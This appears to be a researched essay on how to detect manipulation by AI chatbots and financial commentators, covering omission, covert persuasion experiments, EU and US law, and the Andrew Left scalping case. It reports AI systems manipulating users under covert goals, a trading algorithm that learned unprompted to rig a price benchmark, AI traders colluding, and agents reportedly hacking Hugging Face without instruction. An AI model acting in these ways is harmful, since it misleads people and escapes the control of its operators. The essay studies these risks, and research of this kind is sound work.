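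Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, partly because in about 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the chatbot raised belief by between 7 and 8 points, which was 64% of the standard model's effect. A ban on false statements therefore helped a good deal, but a chatbot that obeyed it could still lead people towards a false conclusion.

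The researchers told GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can build a preference for the truth into a model, and they take the other three models' results as evidence that developers often don't.

Participants in the fourth experiment also drafted social media posts about their theory. The share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard arguments against it, but rose by no more than 8.8 points with any model after they heard arguments for it. Fewer false beliefs may therefore reach other people than the changes in private belief suggest. However, these were mock posts that nobody published.

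Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory had a second conversation, in which an AI model told them they had been misled and rebutted each false claim. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, and it required false claims to rebut.

### Ten true sentences

Costello and colleagues use the term paltering for misleading people with true statements. They distinguish the truth of each claim in an argument from the truth of its conclusion. Rand likewise warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

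Suppose 18 facts bear on whether the battery maker will get its contract, nine favourable and nine unfavourable. Each favourable fact is 1.25 times as likely to turn up if the contract is coming as if it isn't, and the ratio is reversed for each unfavourable fact. Someone who sees all 18 and treats them as separate pieces of evidence will still put the chance of a contract at 40% and value the shares at $32, because the facts cancel out.

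Now suppose an investor asks a chatbot whose operator wants the price to rise. It gives all nine favourable facts and one unfavourable one. The unfavourable fact cancels one of the nine, which leaves eight:

odds of a contract = (0.4 / 0.6) × 1.25⁸ ≈ 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance, so the investor values the shares at 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $20 = $44. Ten true sentences have added an unwarranted $12 to the investor's estimate. The one unfavourable fact may help the deception by making the answer look balanced.

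A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would pass all ten, because the problem is the eight missing facts. The investor mistakenly treated the ten facts as a fair sample. The answer, like the fake customers' praise, would have been much the same whether or not the contract was coming.

Real fact-checks can spot slant but have trouble counting it consistently. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, one chatbot explained a proposal to tax very rich households on gains from assets they have not yet sold. The AI fact-checker scored the passage at 95 out of 100 for accuracy, although its comments noted that the passage dwelt on the drawbacks and favoured Trump's approach. Another passage, in which a chatbot told a participant that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, scored 75, partly because it left out his earlier budgets, which had proposed lower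 Medicare spending.

### A test of balance

The idea of materiality suggests a test of balance, though neither securities law nor these experiments offer a ready-made one. Someone who has not seen the chatbot's answer lists the facts that would change a reasonable person's estimate. A second person then marks which of those facts the answer included. In the battery example, the answer included all nine favourable facts and one of the nine unfavourable ones. If ten of the 18 facts were picked at random, all nine favourable ones would be included about once in 4,900 tries.

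The facts in a good answer are chosen for their importance, not at random, and the important ones may all point the same way. The reviewers should therefore also add the missing facts and see how far the estimate moves. Here the chance of a contract falls from 80% back to 40%, and the value of a share from $44 to $32, so the omissions were material. If the missing facts had moved the estimate by only a few cents, the lopsided count would not have mattered.

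It would also be wrong to aim for an equal number of facts on each side. If there had been nine facts in favour of the contract and only one against, the chatbot's answer would have been fair, and an answer with one of each would have left out eight facts in its favour. Giving equal space to the claim that the moon landing was faked would mislead people in the same way.

The weak point of this test is the list, because a reviewer can skew it by splitting one fact into three, choosing bad facts if they dislike the company or good ones if they like it. Facts also overlap. If the carmaker refits a factory and then advertises jobs there, the advertisement adds little to what the refit already suggested. Having two people with opposing views draw up separate lists and argue over the differences would help. Using an AI model to write the list would save time, but if the same model wrote the answer,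 it may leave out the same facts again.

### Forecasts and opinions

A chatbot's answer about the date of an election is right or wrong as soon as it appears, but a forecast that the battery maker's shares will reach $50 by June may not prove true or false until June. People who want to move a price therefore have good reason to make forecasts.

A 1995 US statute protects many company forecasts from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. McDermott's *SCOTUS*, the law firm's commentary on the Macquarie ruling, predicts that half-truth claims will be harder to bring when the statement is a forecast or an opinion.

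Forecasts and opinions usually imply facts about the present. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors will assume the company had a proper basis for it. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, but several appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

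It is harder to tell whether an AI model sincerely holds an opinion, but an investigator with access to the model can test whether the operator's instructions change its forecast. The investigator asks the model the same question many times, with and without those instructions. Suppose the average forecast for the contract is 40% without them and 70% with them. If the instructions contained no new facts about the company, the extra 30 percentage points came from the operator, not from evidence. The investigator can check any facts given in support of the forecast in the ordinary way.

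One wrong forecast proves little, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. A long record is more useful. If a chatbot has given 20 unrelated events a 70% chance and only eight of them happened, bad luck is a poor explanation, because if the chances really were 70%, eight or fewer would happen only about once in 200 tries. This test can't be applied to vague forecasts. "The shares could reach $50" has no probability and no date, so no later event can show that it was wrong.

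The record also has to be complete. A market that rises or falls each week can follow eight possible sequences over three weeks. A promoter with eight AI-run accounts can have each one predict a different sequence, then delete the seven accounts that were wrong. The remaining account will show three correct predictions in a row, all of them genuine posts.

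## Checking whether people were given reasons or pressured

A chatbot can tell people the truth, leave out nothing important and still pressure them. Suppose a broker that earns a fee on every trade puts an AI assistant in its app, and an investor asks the assistant whether to buy the battery maker's shares at $32. The assistant fairly summarizes the company's prospects. It then adds that 4,000 other customers bought the shares this week, that the price may never be this low again, and that the investor once regretted missing a rally in another stock. All of that is true, but the broker had tried hundreds of endings for such answers and kept the one that led the most customers to buy.

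Whether the broker manipulated the investor depends on the definition of manipulation. Philosophers have not agreed on one, and some doubt that any will work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Influence is hidden if the person being influenced is unaware of it and could not easily find out. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

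The broker's assistant fits this description. The investor can read the words but can't see that the broker picked them for their effect on sales. If the broker displayed a prominent notice explaining how it chose the wording, the influence would no longer be hidden, and the same message would not be manipulation even if just as many people bought.

But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, cites a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Radim Belohrad with the reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The daughter may not realise that her father is trying to make her feel guilty. This reply doesn't work for another of Klenk's cases, in which an employee tries to make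 a recovering alcoholic relapse so that she will lose a promotion to him. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and is open about why.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) argues that a manipulator tries to induce a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. A belief is faulty if it doesn't fit the evidence, for example, and fear is faulty if it doesn't fit the danger. If the broker knows that 4,000 purchases are almost no evidence about the contract, and mentions them to make the investor think otherwise, the broker is manipulating the investor, with or without a notice. If the broker sincerely expects the price to jump tomorrow, the same words are honest advice, even if the broker turns out to be wrong.

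The father is a problem for this account too. He thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by his own standards he is correcting her feelings, yet most people would still call it a guilt trip. A defender can answer that he is mistaken about guilt but not manipulative, since otherwise every honest adviser who made a mistake would be a manipulator. Emotional blackmail is a harder case. If a man threatens to sulk until a friend gives in, the friend may judge accurately how unpleasant the sulking will be. Noggle has since replied that this pressure also produces a mistake, because the friend gives in for quick relief, against their better judgement.

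On Klenk's account, manipulators don't care whether their method shows others good reasons, and choose it for some other purpose, often because it works. Manipulation therefore requires neither secrecy nor error. Klenk first called this "careless influence" but, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, changed the name to "indifference" because "careless" suggested lazy people, while manipulators may plan very carefully. The broker kept whichever ending sold the most shares, so on this account it manipulated the investor, and would have done so even if it had given a notice or sincerely believed in the shares. The account also suits AI systems well, because software that selects wording by sales figures takes no account of reasons, even if nobody at the broker has thought about the investor's feelings.

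A barrister might present only sound evidence, but purely because it wins cases, and would use tears if they worked better. Klenk's account seems to imply that this barrister manipulated the jury, even though the jury heard only good reasons. A defender of the account can reply that the jury was lucky, since it heard good reasons only because they happened to win. This reply is somewhat persuasive for AI, because an operator can switch from facts to flattery as soon as flattery sells better.

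Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation undermines its target's autonomy, while *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, and that any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. If that is right, an investigator can find that the broker manipulated the investor without showing that the investor lost control of the decision. The useful evidence is what the investor could have found out about the assistant, whether the facts justified the urgency, and how the broker chose the wording.

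### Telling a chatbot to manipulate people

None of this shows whether pressure influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested that in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and they measured attempts to manipulate separately from their effects.

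To measure attempts, they counted eight manipulative cues, which they chose after consulting outside experts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cue | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting | "Your children will pay for your caution." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or makes one up | "People without these shares will retire poor." |
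| Othering and maligning | Disparages an outside group or unfairly blames it | "Only greedy short sellers doubt this company." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in other people, the media or institutions | "The financial press is hiding the truth." |
| Doubt in perception | Undermines trust in one's own judgement or memory | "You can't trust your instincts about risk." |
| False promise | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to come | "You will double your money by June." |
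| Social conformity pressure | Pushes people to do what a group does | "Everyone your age is buying." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Stresses a deadline or shortage to force a decision | "Today is your last chance." |

Participants began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal, such as letting local police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one stronger and the other safer. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three conditions:

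- Some talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Others talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal but no instructions to use the cues. The researchers told this chatbot not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- A comparison group turned over cards with written arguments, which also favoured one side.

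Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing what they believed was a real petition or giving up part of their bonus. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the favoured side.

An AI model searched the public policy conversations for the cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had only a covert goal. The next table shows the share of people whose beliefs changed, calculated from the study's counts. People in the "strengthened" rows started out neutral or on the favoured side, and people in the "flipped" rows started out opposed.

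| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, both chatbots beat the cards, but tripling the rate of cues made no statistically significant difference. The cues could still have had an effect, since a rough 95% interval for the difference between the chatbots in flipped beliefs runs from 3 points in favour of the covert goal alone to 10 points in favour of the cues.

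The instructions to manipulate did matter in finance, where they strengthened more beliefs, and in health, where they flipped more. Both differences were statistically significant. It is less clear that the cues were responsible, because the researchers counted them only on public policy, and only the chatbot that wasn't told to use cues was told not to deceive people.

Some cues may backfire. People tended to shift less in the direction the chatbot was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting.

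The study also compared two styles of covert persuasion, rather than manipulation with honest advice. The chatbots in both AI conditions had a goal hidden from the user, so on the hidden influence account both were manipulating people. Even the cards were slanted. A developer that tested only for the pushier style on public policy would have missed most of the effect.

Results also don't carry over easily from one country to another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, for instance, Indian participants were more willing to act, but their beliefs were strengthened less often.

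### What tone reveals

Other detectors of manipulative language also give little indication of how far a conversation changes someone's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the conversation, the model had no hidden incentive, one that was harmful to the user (such as to encourage even high-risk investment), or one that was good for the user. The researchers also varied whether the model knew the user's background and personality. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The resulting dataset, PUPPET, contains what the model wrote and how far each person's belief moved.

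Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on all the conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change. The exception, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Four language models then predicted each person's new rating. The predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, but even the best model was off by about 14 points on average. Since beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, predicting no change for everybody would have been almost as accurate.

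Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still be good at spotting manipulative language, as intended. This is worth doing because an attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails, but it is also hard. The AI judge in the DeepMind study was right about 95% of clear examples, but only 57% of a set made up largely of difficult ones. People may be no better, since experts who labelled a small sample agreed only weakly with the AI judge, and agreed with laypeople slightly less than chance would predict.

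Whether some cues indicate manipulation depends on facts outside the conversation. "Sell before Friday" is false urgency if nothing happens on Friday, but useful advice if trading in the shares stops that day. By the study's definition, an appeal to fear has to exaggerate a danger or make one up, so a detector can't reliably identify one without information about how large the danger is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a guilt trip may be fair if the person is about to do something seriously wrong. A calm message can also mislead. If the broker replaced its pushy ending with a polite but slanted summary, a detector designed to flag pressure would miss it.

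Asking people whether they felt pressured also has problems. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI model and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, yet people rated it above the fundraisers on all seven persuasion methods in the survey, including stirring their emotions and making them expect to regret not giving. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have given higher ratings on every method.

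Tone may be more useful as a clue to the chatbot's instructions. Akbulut and colleagues also had their chatbot talk to users simulated by another AI model. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its responses when it was told to help the user decide, and in 22.3%, about twelve times as often, when it had a covert goal. An investigator shouldn't apply that ratio to another product, since some models may be more dramatic by default, and the rate with a covert goal was much lower with real people. But comparing the model's responses with and without the operator's instructions, which exposes a steered forecast, would also show whether those instructions made the model pushier.

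### When one side is simply better at arguing

An AI system may also have an advantage over people without using pressure. In the political experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI models were instructed to persuade by providing information. They moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000.

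The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but were not significantly more persuasive. They were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. The AI normally replied in under a second and averaged 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words.

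Skill at giving people good reasons is not normally unfair. Few people would say a teacher manipulates a class by explaining things unusually well, and a person who changes their mind after hearing more good reasons has not been wronged. On Noggle's account, an AI model that gives people accurate beliefs and suitable feelings isn't manipulating them, however skilled it is.

Speed is more suspect, because a person who receives 294 words at once may have little chance to think of objections, and a persuader who succeeds for that reason is exploiting limited attention. The researchers raise this possibility, but their follow-up survey gives it little support. People tend to abandon views sooner if they adopted them without much thought, so if speed explained the AI's advantage, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen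 from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen to 5% of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero.

The results from the slowed-down AI also don't show whether people were persuaded by the reasons or by the pace. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, so people had more time to think but were also given fewer reasons. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to deliver all 37 claims at a human pace.

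Klenk's account is harder on the AI's operator. The researchers had the models provide information because that had worked best in the earlier UK experiments. A campaign that did the same to win votes would be in the barrister's position, giving people reasons only because reasons work. It is doubtful that this counts as manipulation, but it leaves voters exposed if the campaign later finds something that works better than giving reasons. They may not notice the change, because people in these experiments could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false claims.

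One side of an argument can also have an unfair advantage over the other. If one campaign uses AI and the other relies on volunteers, voters may hear 37 claims for one candidate and a handful for the other. Even if every conversation were honest and free of pressure, voters would end up with a lopsided view of the election. The researchers note that AI companies could also give one side this advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

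### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique's objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

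The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines interpreting the ban, although they do not bind the courts. Under them, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on factors including how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to decide for themselves.

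The broker's assistant might well use a manipulative technique in this sense, but the harm could be too small to count as significant under the Act. Suppose 50,000 customers each buy ten shares at $32 because of the pressure, and the shares turn out to be worth $30. The customers lose $1 million in total, but each loses only $20, which hardly anyone would call significant. A regulator can consider the number of victims, but the Act gives no figure at which many small losses become a significant harm.

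Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold for harm than the Act does, because causing participants significant harm would have been unethical and because they also wanted to detect minor harms that could add up across a society.

Article 5(1)(a) also requires an effect on people's decisions, so a change in their expectations is not enough. A chatbot that frightened thousands of people into expecting a recession would change the next poll of consumer confidence, but the article would not apply unless the fear also led them, or was likely to lead them, to decisions that did significant harm.

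## Checking what the source hid and intended

A message can be accurate, balanced and calm and still mislead people about the person who sent it. Suppose a well-known commentator posts that the battery maker's shares, now at $32, are worth $50. Readers will take the post more seriously if the commentator seems to have nothing to gain. If the commentator bought shares an hour ago and has already placed an order to sell them at $35, readers who don't know this will give the post too much weight, even if every fact about the company is right.

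In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted a commentator in *United States v. Left* for conduct much like this. The case did not involve AI, but it is a rare criminal trial about what a source hid rather than what he got wrong.

### The case against Andrew Left

Andrew Left founded Citron Research, which published commentary on public companies, and often appeared on cable news. He was best known as a short seller, someone who borrows shares, sells them, and profits if the price falls before buying them back to return to the lender. Selling at $32 and buying back at $28 makes $4 a share, before costs. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) credits him with prescient calls on the property developer China Evergrande in 2012 and the drug company Valeant in 2015, which helped him build a large following.

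Prosecutors said that he exploited this following from March 2018 to October 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, he would bet on a share price rising or falling, prepare to close the bet quickly, publish his commentary and take the profit when the price moved. He entered orders to trade against his own advice before he gave it. He also used cheap options (contracts whose value depends on the share price) that expired no more than five days after he published. Options that expire so soon are better suited to betting on how readers will react this week than on where the share price will be in several months.

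On January 8, 2019, for example, Left bet against Roku, a streaming device maker, and at 9:41 a.m. posted that it was "uninvestible". He then claimed to be "watching ROKU from the side", as if he had no stake. Prosecutors said he made $700,000 that day.

He also profited from praising a stock. In 2018 he announced that Citron had bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and wrote, "We see $165 before we see $120." The price rose to $154 and then fell to $144. According to Moneywise, Left made $960,000 from options he had bought just before the post, without waiting for the price to reach $165.

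After a three-week trial, the jury convicted him on June 1, 2026, on 13 of 17 counts, one for running a securities fraud scheme and 12 for securities fraud. Prosecutors put his profits at more than $21 million.

His lawyer asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form. It included an 18th count, lying to a federal investigator, which had been dropped just before the trial. The judge put off ruling and scheduled sentencing for August 31. He faced up to 25 years in prison. As of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported a sentence, a ruling on the mistrial request or an appeal.

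### Why accurate research was not a defence

The prosecution did not depend on Left's reports being untrue, according to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026). Regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised. The law firm calls the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on his trading rather than on false research.

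The case against Left concerned what he had let readers believe about himself. In Fenwick's illustration, he might predict that a share would lose half its value over several months when he had already placed orders to buy it back within hours, after a modest fall. Prosecutors also said that he presented himself as independent while hiding payments from hedge funds and coordinating trades with them. They argued that his private messages showed he did not always believe his own posts.

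Lawyers call this practice scalping, or recommending a security while secretly planning to trade the other way. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an investment adviser who did this had to tell subscribers. Left's prosecutors relied on the idea of a half-truth. They cited *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023), in which a New York court held that someone who publicly recommends shares takes on a "duty to tell the whole truth". The Nvidia post fits the description of a half-truth, since Left told readers that he had bought but not that he was about to sell.

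Defendants in scalping cases don't have to be famous. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* reports that a New York judge denied a new trial to a trader found liable for a $2.5 million penny stock scheme.

Left testified in his own defence and told the jury, "I say what I believe." He pointed out that no law says how long a commentator must hold a position after publishing, and he later called it inconceivable that his posts could have moved the share prices of such large companies. An event study can test only the last of these claims.

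A short seller can sincerely believe that a $32 share is worth $16 and still buy it back at $30, because the fall might take a year and one good earnings report could wipe out the gain. Closing a position early is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Orders to close it that were placed before publication are stronger evidence, because they show what the author planned while writing. A commentator who decides to sell only after seeing the price jump changed plans after publishing, so there was no hidden plan to sell.

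Before the trial, Left's lawyers also argued that making him reveal his trading plans would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. They added that readers lost no property, since everyone who traded got the shares or money they had bargained for. The trial court rejected both arguments, but Fenwick expects him to raise them again on appeal.

### Whether honest critics will go quiet

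Short sellers have a financial reason to look for fraud that a company's managers and many of its shareholders would prefer not to find. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict "will scare them into silence", because critics will fear prosecution for publishing negative research and selling quickly. If that happens, share prices could become less accurate even as commentary becomes more honest.

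The risk to critics depends on how far the duty to tell the whole truth extends. If it only forbids misleading statements about one's own position, an honest critic can comply by saying nothing about that position or describing it accurately. If recommending a share is enough to trigger the duty, as *Gallagher* suggests, a critic who never mentions trading could also be at risk.

Some firms have responded by disclosing more. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, the short-selling firm Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin buying back "a substantial majority" of its position when it published a report. It has since added "possibly all". Such a notice is easy to add and still allows a quick exit, so the verdict need not end this kind of research. But firms cannot know whether a jury will find a notice clear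 enough. Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026), in *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller*, consider it too early to say whether fewer critical reports will appear. They also warn that baseless reports can seriously harm companies.

### The European rule on hidden positions

European Union law deals with this conduct more directly. Article 12(2)(d) of the Market Abuse Regulation covers people who use traditional or electronic media to voice an opinion about a financial instrument in which they already have a position. If they then profit from the opinion's effect on the price, this counts as manipulation unless they disclosed the conflict of interest in a "proper and effective way" when they gave the opinion.

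Suppose a commentator quietly buys the battery maker's shares, posts a sincere and well-argued case for them, and sells after the price rises. In the EU, staying silent about the shares is enough to break the rule, even if nothing in the post is false or insincere and the commentator makes no claim about trading. In the United States, the defence would argue that this was a pure omission, which falls outside Rule 10b-5(b) under *Macquarie*, and the outcome could depend on whether the court followed *Gallagher*.

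The Roku trade, as prosecutors described it, would be a simple case under the European rule. The Nvidia trade would be harder, because Left said that Citron had bought shares. A court would have to decide whether effective disclosure of the conflict includes the plan to sell. It should, because readers who know that an author owns shares may assume that the author will gain only if the forecast comes true.

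Article 12(2)(d) applies only to people with a position, so other interests need other rules. For example, a broker that earns a fee on every trade might own none of the shares its AI assistant recommends. Article 20 of the same regulation covers more of these cases by requiring people who produce or spread investment recommendations to disclose their interests and conflicts. In the United States, under section 17(b) of the Securities Act, anyone who describes a security in return for payment from an issuer, underwriter or dealer must disclose the payment and its amount.

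### Would the influence survive disclosure?

These rules suggest testing whether the message would have moved people as far if they had known who stood to gain from it. An investigator can use this test outside a courtroom, although neither the Left case nor the EU regulation states it in this form. The test is close to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but narrower because it covers only hidden interests.

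Suppose readers think the battery maker's commentator is independent and respond as investors did to the fake customers' praise. They would raise their estimate of the chance of a contract from 40% to about 67%, and their estimate of a share's value from $32 to $40.

Now tell them that the commentator owns shares and will sell within the hour. They may decide that such a person would praise the company 90% of the time if the contract were coming and 75% of the time if it weren't:

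odds of a contract = (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.90 / 0.75) = 0.8

Odds of 0.8 to 1 mean a chance of about 44%, which makes the shares worth $33.33. Of the $8 rise, $6.67 depended on readers not knowing about the commentator's plans.

The result would be different if the post had simply linked to the carmaker's filing about refitting its factory. Readers can check the filing, and it is equally good evidence no matter who points it out. The price would stay near $40 after disclosure, unless readers suspected that the commentator had left out other filings.

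An investigator can run the test as an experiment by showing one group the original message and another group the same message with a plain statement of the author's interest. The statement has to be specific, because readers would learn much less from "The author may hold positions in companies mentioned" than from "the author owns 10,000 shares and has placed an order to sell them at $35".

Failing the test does not prove manipulation. Readers who distrust short sellers might dismiss a report that contains solid proof of fraud, and disclosure would then make their estimate less accurate. The investigator should therefore also ask whether knowing the source's interest would change a reasonable reader's estimate, which applies the legal standard of materiality to the source. Passing the test also proves little on its own, since investors might fear an invented product recall just as much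 if they knew a short seller had reported it.

### What happens when people learn that AI wrote a message

Experiments on AI labels may not show how well disclosure works in practice. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier. GPT-4o wrote messages, each in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants saw an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

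Support for the policy rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have removed at most about 1.7 points of the roughly 10-point shift. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, which could be chance. Older participants were an exception, as their shift was 3.13 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label.

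Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. The label therefore gave most readers information they lacked, but it didn't change how they judged the argument.

Other studies have found that people respond less favourably to messages they think AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people preferred vaccine messages that seemed to come from health authorities. The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Asking people how persuasive a message is differs from measuring whether it changed their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of a message's quality don't reliably predict its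 effect. In another study from the survey, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

AI labels therefore look like a weak cure for manipulation. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels may still help people decide what to read, and that their results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024. They also corrected the factual errors in the messages and chose policies that few people have firm views on. An argument that persuades through accurate facts should arguably work equally well whoever wrote it, so the result doesn't show that a label would fail to protect people from a dishonest message.

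It also doesn't show that disclosing a financial interest would fail. Readers can't tell from the label "An AI wrote this" who paid for the message, who chose its conclusion or who gains if they believe it. An honest charity and a stock promoter could both use it. For the fake customer accounts that praised the battery maker, the useful disclosure would be that one person ran them all and owned the shares. Users of an AI assistant with hidden instructions usually know already that they are talking to an AI, so the useful disclosure would be about the instructions.

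### When nobody meant to mislead anyone

Left had plans to hide, but an AI system may mislead the market without anyone planning it. This is hard to address under US law because the main fraud rule requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that ordinary carelessness is not enough. Appeals courts do accept recklessness, which they define as an extreme departure from ordinary care where the danger was known or too obvious to miss.

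University of Michigan law professor Gabriel Rauterberg and colleagues including Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman built a simulated stock market and trained an algorithm to trade in it for profit (Rauterberg, 2025, *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*). The algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average price of the market's trades weighted by the number of shares in each. Trillions of dollars in real contracts depend on benchmarks that use market trades.

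The algorithm learned to trade heavily at a loss, because doing so moved the benchmark and made the contract worth more than the trades cost. An invented example shows how this can pay. The algorithm has a contract to sell 100,000 battery shares at the day's benchmark price. Other traders exchange 40,000 shares at $32. The algorithm then buys 10,000 shares so aggressively that it pays $33 on average:

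benchmark = (40,000 × $32 + 10,000 × $33) / 50,000 = $32.20

If the shares are still worth $32, the algorithm has overpaid by $10,000. But its contract brings in an extra $20,000 (100,000 × $0.20), so it gains $10,000 overall. The people who sold it the overpriced shares also gain $10,000, and whoever must buy at the benchmark price loses $20,000. The other traders in the simulations also gained overall, so they had no reason to complain.

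Nobody had told the algorithm to move the benchmark. The researchers got the same kind of behaviour from two separate training methods, one choosing from a fixed list of actions and the other from a continuous range. Rauterberg argues that a person who traded this way on purpose would plausibly have committed manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds 'Dumb' AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025) describes other simulations in which AI traders fixed prices together without explicit instructions. These simulations show that ordinary profit-seeking can lead to such strategies, but not how often it does in real markets.

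The same could happen with words. A broker that trained its assistant to increase sales might unintentionally make it misleading, much as models in the UK experiments tended to become less accurate when they became more persuasive.

Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, has written that manipulation law was "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", according to the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). OpenAI's agents later hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human instruction. The incident prompted Hall to ask, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* (September 2026), whether there is a substitute for scienter (intent to deceive) if no person is behind a financial crime.

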